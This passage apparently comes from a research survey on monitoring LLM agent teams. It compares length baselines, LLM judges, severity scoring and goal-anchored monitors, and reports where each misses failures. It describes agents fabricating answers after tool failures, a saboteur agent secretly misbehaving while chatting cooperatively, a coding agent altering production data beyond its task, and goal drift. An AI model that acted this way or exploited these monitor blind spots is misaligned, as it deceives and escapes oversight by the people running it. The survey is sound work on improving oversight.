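The effect of length changes direction between airline and retail runs. Failed airline runs had longer transcripts than successful ones, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.74. Failed retail runs had slightly shorter transcripts, and the AUROC was 0.46. A monitor trained on airline runs to flag long transcripts would therefore do slightly worse than chance on retail runs.

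Naagarajan and Streif's own detector reads the agent model's internal activations, which many developers can't access, and scored 0.79. The score fell to 0.68 when they controlled for transcript length, so even this detector relied partly on length. If 1% of runs failed and the false-alarm rate were 10%, only 6% of the runs it flagged would be real failures. They recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

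Their criticism is also relevant to LumiMAS, whose execution detector uses running time and token counts. Solomon and colleagues designed at least two of their attacks to exhaust the team by making it repeat work. A simple limit on running time might have caught many of those runs, and comparing the detector with such a limit would show how much the autoencoder adds.

Length and position matter even more when a monitor has to name the step where a run went wrong. In three groups of tau-bench runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time without reading the runs. It scored this well because of how the failures were labeled. When an agent gives up, no single action causes the failure, so Naagarajan and Streif followed a convention and labeled the step where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. They also replayed the runs to find the first action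 after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures had such an action, and on failures of that kind the rule did little better than chance.

On the automatically generated part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by agent teams, the best rule that ignores the content is to guess the first step rather than the last. This is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6% there, so the weakest does worse than this rule.

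## Tests of LLM judges that read the trace

Monitors that measure the shape of a run tend to miss faults that change only its content, such as a wrong number in the right format. An LLM judge reads the content, so it could in principle catch these faults, but its performance depends heavily on the question it is asked. Researchers have found that the best judges are fairly good at ranking failures by severity but poor at finding the step where a run went wrong.

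### How a judge is built

To build a judge, a developer gives a language model the trace, a definition of each failure to look for, often a few human-labelled traces, and a format for the verdict. For example, Cemri and colleagues used o1 to label traces with MAST failure modes, and it returned the modes it found in each trace with a reason for each. The format lets a program count the verdicts, and people can use the reasons to check them.

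The prompt also limits what the judge can report. The judge can't detect that an agent skipped a test if the developer gives it only the final answer, and it can't record a type of failure if the form has no category for it.

### Why 94% accuracy can hide missed failures

Cemri and colleagues compared o1's labels with those of their experts, first without labelled examples in the prompt and then with them.

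| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| With examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

The examples clearly helped, but o1 still missed 23% of the failures the experts labelled. Accuracy is high anyway because each trace requires 14 decisions, one per failure mode, and the right answer is usually "absent". The published rates imply the experts marked a mode as present in about 16% of decisions. For 1,000 decisions, the counts would be roughly as follows.

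| | o1: present | o1: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: present | 120 | 36 | 156 |
| Experts: absent | 24 | 820 | 844 |

In most of the 940 correct decisions, no failure was present. A labeller that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, which is why the examples raised it much more than they raised accuracy.

The test was also small, since the researchers had only 21 human-labelled traces. Even if they tested o1 on all of them, the experts would have marked only about 46 failures, and the examples would have helped o1 find about seven more of those. The kappa of 0.79 on unfamiliar systems measures agreement among human annotators, not o1's performance.

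Agreement studies like this one measure how closely a judge's use of a set of definitions matches the experts'. They can't show how many failures both overlooked, because a failure that neither marks counts as agreement. This study also doesn't show whether o1 can tell failed runs from successful ones, since MAST labels occur in both.

### Judges that agree on the verdict but not on the type of failure

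To compare judges, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B the final response from each MAESTRO run, the reference answer and the same list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run was broadly correct but disagreed on the type of failure, as they did for the reply about the Gujarat Legislative Assembly.

The judges also had trouble recognising timeouts and exceptions, because they received no runtime signals. If a planning agent keeps rejecting a correct answer until the run times out, a judge may find that answer in the history and pass the run, even though the user never received a result. Ma and colleagues therefore preferred a judge that also received runtime signals. The program that stops a run can record the timeout without a judge.

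A developer who uses failure types to decide what to repair first could reach a different decision by changing the judge. Disagreement about types may not matter much if the developer only wants to count failures.

Tests with newer models have also been inconclusive. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, released in 2026, and a smaller model they call gpt-mini to assign MAST labels to 851 traces from ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One. They scored the judges against the labels in the MAST release, most of which o1 had assigned. They used Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 14 failure modes, so a mode with fewer than 20 examples counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 when given only the trace and the list of modes, and 0.363 with Cemri and colleagues' prompt.

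The o1 judge had reached an F1 of 0.80 against the experts' labels. Part of the gap is probably due to rare modes being weighted equally. GPT-5.4 and o1 may also interpret the definitions differently, and a low score can't show which of them is right.

Liu and colleagues then told the judges how the agents in each team communicated. They distinguished four arrangements: a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next; a hub, in which one agent coordinates the others; a group of equal peers; and a shared message pool that all the agents read. The prompt named the team's arrangement and described its typical problems, such as no agent taking responsibility for checks in a shared pool. It also gave the frequency of each failure mode under that arrangement in 400 other traces.

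| Judge | Traces | Trace only | With communication structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini | 851 from MAST | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4 | 851 from MAST | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| gpt-mini | 961 with injected faults | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.4 | 961 with injected faults | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The large gain for gpt-mini may have little to do with communication. In the MAST traces, each framework has only one communication arrangement (a chain for ChatDev, a shared pool for MetaGPT), so the judge can also learn from the frequencies in the prompt which labels are common for that framework. On traces from other systems with injected faults, where those frequencies would be less useful, gpt-mini gained only 0.017.

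The method could still save money, since Liu and colleagues estimate that it would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4 on 1,000 runs of one team. When a language model had to work out the arrangement from the trace, gpt-mini scored 0.346, almost as much as with the true arrangement.

### A food-ordering agent whose judge had no say

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many known defects the automatic checks had caught. They studied a single agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns, a language model judged each one, and human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the tool calls.

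In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems and the service's automatic gate had caught two of them, a false-negative rate of 78%. With only nine problems, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none of the conversations.

These figures provide little evidence of what the language model detected, because the gate did not use its verdicts. The judge marked each conversation as pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. It mainly detected explicit failures, so it could hardly have caught the semantic ones.

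In its notes on a set of 220 conversations, however, the judge suspected a bug in 125. In 114 of those notes, it described trouble with the cart or the order confirmation. It filed 113 of them under brand voice because the form had no suitable category, and none of them reached the gate.

Adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate would therefore be a sensible first repair, and it would not require a better model. It is unclear how much this would help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes with a keyword program and did not match them to the defects people had confirmed, so the judge's recall and precision are unknown. A judge that notes a possible bug in 57% of conversations may also raise many false alarms.

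Some of the defects would be hard to detect for a judge that concentrates on the latest reply. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, said they had just realised they were allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reader can only assess the agent's response by comparing the allergy with the items already in the cart. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge as least likely to catch problems like this, which depend on several turns, and more likely to catch an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

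Human reviewers miss defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The reviewers' counts are therefore probably too low, and a recall figure based on them leaves out any defects that everyone overlooked.

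### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

Researchers can estimate the true failure rate from the share of runs that a judge flags if they know the judge's sensitivity (recall) and its specificity, the share of successful runs it leaves unflagged. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The judge flags some real failures and some successes, so

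observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The invented monitor from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of about 0.956 and an observed rate of 12%. The formula gives (0.12 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.956 − 1), or 0.076 / 0.756, which is the correct failure rate of 10%.

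The result is much less stable for a weak judge. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.20 that flags 10% of conversations. The table uses their formula and adds a row for a specificity of 0.90.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.90, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, so the same 10% could mean that half the conversations are defective or that none are. Zhang and colleagues did not measure specificity. They also measured sensitivity as the share of recurring problems detected, but the formula needs the share of defective conversations detected. They therefore present the calculation as an illustration, not an estimate for the coffee service.

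The correction gives no answer for a gate that never raises an alarm. Such a gate has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes both the numerator and the denominator of the formula zero. Even when the correction works, it estimates only how many runs failed, so somebody still has to find them.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding the cause of a failed run. Its 184 failed traces are labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the traces, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams such as Magentic-One and average about 52 steps.

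In the original experiments, judges that read the trace one step at a time were better at finding the faulty step, because language models have trouble retrieving details from long texts. Judges that read the whole trace at once were better at naming the agent at fault, which requires comparing the behaviour of several agents.

A judge is also more likely to name the right agent by luck than the right step. In a team of three, a random guess at the agent is right a third of the time. Step accuracy, the share of traces for which the judge names the exact step, is the stricter measure.

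The best recent results come from *DCFA* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested LivePlan. They compared their method with five others on six models.

| Method | Model | Step accuracy, generated teams | Step accuracy, hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | GPT-5 | 15.9% | 3.4% |
| Step by step | GPT-5 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
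| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.2% | 22.4% |

On the generated teams, GPT-5 with the whole trace did no better than the rule that always names the first step. DCFA did much better, but its best score on the longer traces amounts to 14 correct answers out of 58. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models might well score higher.

DCFA first has a language model list everything in the trace that looks slightly wrong. The model then builds a graph of which steps led to which later ones and picks a likely decisive error. A second model examines the neighbouring steps in the graph. For each step, it generates a corrected version of the run up to that point and predicts the final answer, and a program measures how much closer that answer comes to the correct one. DCFA then chooses the step whose correction seems to matter most. It doesn't rerun the agents, so it depends on how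 well the second model predicts what would have happened.

This second stage raises the average accuracy across models and both groups of traces from 30.1% to 32.7%, but it increases the time per trace from about 32 seconds to 300.

One trace shows why the task is difficult even for a careful reader. A team had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure language. At step 8, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution from them. The team answered "k", but the correct character was a backtick. DCFA named step 12, which matches the benchmark's label, and its stated reason was that correcting the earlier steps would not have fully resolved the failure. A reader could reasonably blame step 8, and some of the wrong answers on this benchmark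 may be disagreements of this kind.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the argument by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, some of them single-agent. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know which step caused the failure, although a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one that arises on its own.

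DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which a developer running a live service usually doesn't have. *BLADE* (2026) runs a more realistic test on 1,228 failures from both benchmarks, withholding the correct answer from every method. It also removes leftover data from the Who&When Pro traces that would have revealed where the planted error was, because a judge with access to those data might score well without analyzing the run.

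### Scoring how serious a failure is

Operators of a service with thousands of runs a day also need to know which failures to look at first. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the widest test of how well recent judges rank failures by severity. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, took real sessions with coding agents and had a language model insert a failure into each one. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. Sixteen judges then scored 2,904 sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Apollo told each judge which kind of failure to look for, but not what the model had inserted or where. None of the sessions involved teams of agents with assigned roles.

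Apollo compared the judges' scores with reference scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a judge puts the sessions in the same order as the reference and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.90, the best result for a single judge. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 and its scores were off by about one point on average, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.69. Extended reasoning helped the small models but made little difference to the strongest ones. For most judges, ignored instructions were the hardest failures to score and deletions were relatively easy.

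A judge can rank sessions well and still work poorly with a fixed alarm threshold. In one session, an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests ran the full production pipeline and changed production data. In another, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, which was minor because tokens of that type are public.

| Scorer | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
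| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 flags both sessions, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro flag neither, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro classify both correctly. Two sessions are too few to choose a judge, but a developer who switches models should reset the threshold.

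Averaging the scores of different models helped a little. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together reached a correlation of 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Apollo picked the best combinations using the same sessions it scored them on. Asking one model several times helped much less, because its answers tend to share the same bias. Models from the same company also share biases, and the errors of some pairs of Claude models correlated at 0.78. A second Claude judge therefore adds less information than a judge from another company.

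The reference scores came from language models too. Apollo used several models in a multi-stage process, told them what the inserted failure was, and adjusted the process until its results matched the researchers' view in 99 of 100 sessions. Apollo warns that the reference may still be biased. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than any judge agreed with the reference, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. Apollo did not report how many failures the judges would catch at a given threshold, or how often they would flag a harmless session.

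### When teammates do the monitoring

Monitoring by the agents themselves can disturb a run, whereas a judge that reads the finished trace can't. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this with teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each team had 180 seconds to chop, cook and serve as many soups as possible while talking in a shared chat. In most of the 720 games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time while remaining cooperative in the chat.

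The misbehaving agent said one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places. The other agents received one of two prompts. The weaker one told them to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. The stronger one also told them to identify who was causing the problem and tell that agent directly.

| Misbehaviour | Soups with weaker prompt | Soups with stronger prompt |
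|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Says one thing, does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over other agents' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped most against misplaced ingredients, the hardest case, but it cut the output of a normal team by 37.5%. In the chat logs, agents blamed teammates for ordinary delays. Each accusation interrupted both the agent making it and the agent answering it, so the team spent time on problems that would have resolved on their own.

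With these averages, the stronger prompt makes a normal team serve 3.0 fewer soups and a team whose ingredients go missing serve 2.1 more. It would raise the overall average only if more than about 59% of teams had such a saboteur. The 59% is rough because the averages appear to come from one of the three kitchen layouts. Across all three, a normal team with the weaker prompt served 7.4 soups.

Knowing which agent was responsible was often not enough for the team to recover. Teammates named the misbehaving agent in at least 88% of games for every type of misbehaviour. But when ingredients went missing, they named the agent and described the problem in the same message in only 31% of games, compared with 61% when an agent's words and actions differed. In many of the games with missing ingredients, they repeated a request such as "bring the tomato slice to the board now", and the team recovered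 little.

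## Experiments with monitors that check a run against its goal

Many of the judges described so far had to infer from the trace what the agents should have done. A goal-anchored monitor instead checks the run against a stored reference, such as the contract in the discount example. Only a few experiments have measured how much this helps. The results are good when the reference is correct and the comparison is narrow, but mistakes in the reference or the comparison can cancel the benefit.

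### Keeping the reference outside the conversation

A developer, or a program that reads the company's policies, writes the reference before the run starts, and the agents can't change it. The monitor compares the agents' output with the reference at each handoff or only at the end. If the two conflict, the monitor can log a warning and let the run continue, halt the run, or send the output back for revision.

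The monitor's reference has to stay outside the conversation because agents alter what they pass on. *EAIR* (2026) examined agent teams doing office work, in which a manager's message passes through several agents before an email goes to a customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 (93.8%) left out the uncertainty the manager had expressed. In one run, a false claim of approval developed over five handoffs and ended up in the email. Yet 89.3% of all runs contained an explicit record that the approval was absent or that nobody had submitted the request. A monitor that looked up the approval status before the email went out would not have needed to rely on the summaries.

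An agent can also follow its own instructions and still break the original rule. In the experiments of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the last agent has instructions to stop for explicit blockers but not for caveats, so it goes ahead if the reviewer's "must" arrives as a caveat. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, where "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

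Having the goal in its instructions may not keep an agent from drifting either. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise a fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but they often drifted from it when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had done so. An LLM monitor that reads the whole conversation might be open to the same influence, but the study did not test monitors.

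Either code or a language model can make the comparison. For the 40% discount, code compares 40 with 10 and returns the same verdict every time, but someone first has to turn the contract into fields and rules. A language model can read the contract as prose and decide whether a handoff still serves the goal. This covers requirements nobody has coded, but the verdict may change with the model or the wording. Giving an LLM judge the full task specification also does not always make it more accurate.

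*AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that combines the two. It converts the current goal and the agent's next action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how different they are. The monitor is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to actions that only gather information. A language model then confirms the high-risk alarms. Embeddings are a fairly crude way to compare an action with a contract, since "apply a 10% discount" and "apply a 40% discount" probably have almost the same embedding.

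### Maat in six simulated businesses

The largest test of coded comparison in agent teams is Elina's evaluation of Maat, the contract checker from the discount example. Elina, whose company owns Maat, built six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials ran with no checking, with checking that only issued warnings, or with checking that could halt a run. The published comparison uses the first and last modes.

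Elina planted errors in data the agents would trust, because capable models often resist a direct instruction to make a mistake. A program then scored each run from 0 to 7 using seven coded checks and no language model. In one insurance run, the payout had grown to €1,310 although the contract specified €810, and Maat stopped the run before the payment agent received the figure. In an e-commerce run, Maat found the same product at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three marketplaces.

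Maat halted 94 of the 174 runs it was able to halt. Elina read all 94. Of these halts, 45 caught a planted defect and 13 caught a real defect that nobody had planted, such as a total that did not match its line items. One was a justified escalation to a human. The other 35 were false alarms on correct work, so about 63% of the halts were justified.

| Workflow | Runs with Maat | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, paired runs (pairs kept) | Change if unexplained halts count as failed work |
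|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales, from lead to invoice | 25 | 20 | 8 | +29.1% (17) | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 25 | 22 | 17 | +11.1% (9) | −60.8% |
| Software development | 25 | 7 | 3 | +0.8% (19) | −23.1% |
| Analysis of company processes | 30 | 5 | 0 | +7.7% (30) | +7.7% |
| E-commerce agency | 45 | 18 | 1 | +10.6% (44) | +8.3% |
| Health insurance claims | 24 | 22 | 6 | +19.1% (16) | −21.1% |

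The paired comparison matches each run under Maat with an unchecked run that had the same planted error and starting conditions. It leaves out 39 pairs in which Maat halted the run but the scoring program could not link the halt to a verified defect. In the remaining pairs, scores were 7.7% to 29.1% higher with Maat in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. These are best-case results because the comparison excludes nearly all of Maat's mistakes.

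The last column treats the same 39 halts as runs that delivered nothing. Teams with Maat then score below teams without it in four of the six workflows. The 39 unexplained halts do not exactly match the 35 false alarms because the scoring program classified a few cases differently from Elina. In hospital triage, the program credits at least one halt that Elina judged to be a false alarm.

For a real company, the effect would probably lie between the two columns. If a person reviews each halted run, a false alarm takes some of that person's time but does not lose the order. But a justified halt earns full marks even though the customer has not yet received a correct invoice, so the scores measure damage prevented more than work completed. In the paired runs, early halts cut the cost of model calls by about half in the sales and insurance workflows, because the later agents never ran.

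Faulty code and configuration caused the false alarms, and the agents' work was correct. In 22 cases, a safety mechanism carried over its state from earlier trials and switched Maat to its strictest setting. Maat then required a source for each value but checked only one place for it, so it missed sources the agents had given elsewhere. In eight cases, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing information. Four halts blocked correct decisions to pay €0 because the stored reference specified a payable claim. In the last case, Maat read the number of transactions per country as a tax rate.

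Checking runs against their goal added almost nothing in software development, probably because the agents kept returning to the original specification and could correct one another. Such a check adds more when each agent sees only what the previous one passed on.

The published results do not include recall, so the share of defective handoffs that Maat missed is unknown. A run may have raised no alarm because it was correct, because the agent repaired the planted error, because an earlier halt ended the run before the relevant check, or because the rule read the wrong field. Elina's audit found that Maat's intended checks had not caught two kinds of planted error, an inflated usage figure and a changed patient identifier.

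### The scoring error in the first version

The first version of Elina's paper reported gains of 2.9% to 26.5% in all six workflows. It stated that a halt earned credit only if Maat had found the planted defect. But in three workflows (sales, hospital triage and software development), the scoring program gave full marks to any halt before the final output, so a monitor that stopped every run at the first handoff would have received a perfect score there.

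The insurance and e-commerce scorers were also too lenient, because they counted any blocking alarm as a detection of the planted defect. The insurance scorer also penalised teams running without Maat when they correctly refused a claim. With the expected payout corrected, the full set of insurance runs averaged 5.92 points without Maat and 5.83 with it. The 19.1% gain in the table comes only from runs in which the insurer should have paid.

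Elina found these errors after publication, rescored the saved transcripts and withdrew the claim that Maat improves every workflow. She has since fixed the faults that caused the false alarms and replayed the saved outputs through the new version of Maat, but the second version of the paper contains no new live runs. Any test of a monitor that can halt a run could have the same problem, so researchers should state how stopping correct work affects the score.

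### Checking answers after a tool has failed

A language model used as a monitor can be even less reliable than a badly configured program if the question it is asked is too broad. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied single agents, not teams, on 30 tasks with files, databases and web requests. They made tools fail in nine ways, such as a timeout, a refused permission or a result with missing rows. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs without a monitor, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

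In an early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, a language model decided whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The other 33 probably rejected honest reports that the data were unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues attribute the poor result to asking the model to judge correctness when it had no way to verify it.

They replaced this single question with four checks:

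1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
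4. A language model decides only whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task.

The prompt for the fourth check tells the model that code has already verified the numbers, that it should not judge fabrication or arithmetic, and that it must never veto an honest report of missing data. After a veto the agent may revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily destroy correct work.

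Only the fourth check is strictly goal-anchored. The first three mainly compare the answer with tool results, so the experiment can show what a goal check adds after code has checked the numbers.

| Outcome | No monitor | Coded checks only | Coded checks and LLM goal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

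Adding the goal check reduced fabrication by a further 2.6 percentage points and raised correct answers by 1.6 points. The version without it had already produced most of the improvement, though not necessarily through its coded checks. In both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, also monitored the run after an error and gave advice. This took an average of 6.4 model calls per run with the full monitor. The agents may have benefited from that advice as much as from the final checks.

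The benefit also varied by model. Correct answers from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 19% to 39%, but for Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points while fabrication also fell, by 6.9 points. The recalculation sometimes relied on a wrong interpretation of the task, for example when the answer was a converted total, and rejected correct answers.

The monitor was weakest against incomplete data, the most silent fault. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Recalculating the sum from the same rows would give the same wrong total. For this type of fault, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1% with all four checks, and rose slightly to 40.7% with the coded checks alone. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs because it was triggered only by error messages. A stored end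 state that included the expected number of rows would catch the missing half, if someone knew that number in advance.

### The objective check in ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a simulated software company and one of the agent teams they had studied for MAST. In the main text of their paper, they say that adding a check against the high-level objective improved task success by 15.6%. The appendix gives the rise as 15.6 percentage points, from 25.0% to 40.6%, or from 8 to 13 of the 32 programming tasks.

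The appendix also describes the change differently. ChatDev originally went through its phases once. In the new design, the team could return to earlier phases, and the run ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or when the run reached a limit on the number of rounds. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this check from the effect of having more chances to revise.

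Five extra successes are also weak evidence. Even if the new design broke none of the eight programs that had worked before, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. Rewriting the roles without adding the new loop, which included telling the test engineer to cover special cases, raised success on the 32 tasks to 34.4%.

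Cemri and colleagues ran a larger test on AG2, with 200 school maths problems and six repetitions. They added a verifier that had to compare the agents' solutions with the values in the original problem and reject any value an agent had assumed. Such a check could have caught the team that treated 20 fish as a price of $20. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but only from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

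A simpler change, a single, better-organised prompt with a verification section, did at least as well with both models, reaching 89.0% with GPT-4o and 89.8% with GPT-4. The separate verifier was probably unnecessary for these problems, perhaps because every agent could already see the whole problem.

### Detecting drift from the goal

A goal-anchored monitor should catch what researchers often call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines this as an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its original instructions over time. In an agent team, drift can also arise when an agent puts its own role above the common goal. For example, a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt may keep rejecting correct ones, as the planning agent did in some of the MAESTRO runs.

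*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) tested a monitor for this problem in a team of five agents that searched for answers to factual questions. The monitor, called a steering agent, saw the original question and each handoff. It could let a message pass, add a note for the next agent, or reject the message and ask for another attempt.

The steering agent first makes a quick judgment about whether intervening is worthwhile, and only then reasons about what to do. To train it, Shen and colleagues took intermediate points from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each one, and compared the final scores with those of runs that continued without steering. The priority of a point *s* is the average size of the difference:

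q(s) = (1/G) Σ |R_j − b|

Here G is the number of interventions tried, R_j is the average final score after intervention *j*, and b is the average score without steering. If b is 0.5 and two interventions lead to scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the priority is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.3. Because the formula ignores whether the score rises or falls, a high priority means only that an intervention there could change the score a lot, not that the run has drifted. A second part of the training rewards interventions that raise the score.

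| Steering | Average F1 | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | – | 9.2 |
| Untrained, on about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, on about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The untrained model hurt the team's performance even though it had the correct goal. When it intervened at every handoff, the team took more than twice as many turns and its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell by 7.1 points. After training, the same model raised the score by 5.3 points. Most of the gain came from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team still did slightly worse than with no steering.

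The steering agent was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2025, so a stronger untrained model might well do better. Shen and colleagues measured the answers but not the steering agent's alarms, so its recall and precision are unknown. In a separate experiment with a single agent, an untrained model that checked the run against its goal only at the end lowered the average F1 by about a point, while untrained steering during the run raised it by 1.8 points.

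Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) measured detection directly in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a security study of single agents. They scored more than 10,000 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can divert an agent from its task, and took the correct labels from the state of the environment after each run. Their monitor's AUROC was 0.843 with no information about the agent's purpose, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration, and 0.949 with an organised profile of the agent's purpose.

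The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. Copty and colleagues extract it from company policy, the agent's role description and the developer's configuration, with company policy taking precedence. For comparison, AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's current request, reached 0.909. The choice of reference can matter a great deal. If an invoicing agent grants a 40% discount because a salesperson asked for it, the agent follows the request but violates the contract.

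*Agent Drift* (2026) measures how stable the behaviour of agent teams remains over long periods. This differs from measuring distance from the goal, because a team can be consistently wrong. The study's 847 workflows were simulated, as *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points out. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents turn a product report into an advertisement, and GPT-5 rates from 1 to 10 how far the advertisement has moved from the report. This second study uses the ratings to show that drift occurs, and does not test how accurately GPT-5 detects it.

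### Wrong, vague and outdated references

A stored reference can make an agent repeat a mistake. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) includes a task with four calendar events called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the one with customers, and later says only "that meeting" and "it", so the agent may cancel a different event. Locking the choice after the first step prevents this. But if the agent picks the wrong item at the start, the lock makes every later step use that item too. In one of the traced workflows, this led to three wrong actions in a row.

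Maat had a similar problem in the sales workflow. The stored reference contained one customer's contract, but Elina used it for all five customers in the test, so the checks that depended on the contract were meaningful for only one of them.

If the goal is vague, a monitor may have nothing definite to compare a run against. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word each day, and its agents wrote a program with a fixed list of words. It is debatable whether that violates the request. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, the agents still used one, but a monitor could then have identified the violation.

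Users can also have good reasons to change a goal during a run. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents in conversations where a simulated user edits the original goal. The grader scores the result against the final version. A monitor that stored only the first message would raise a false alarm when the agent followed the updated goal.

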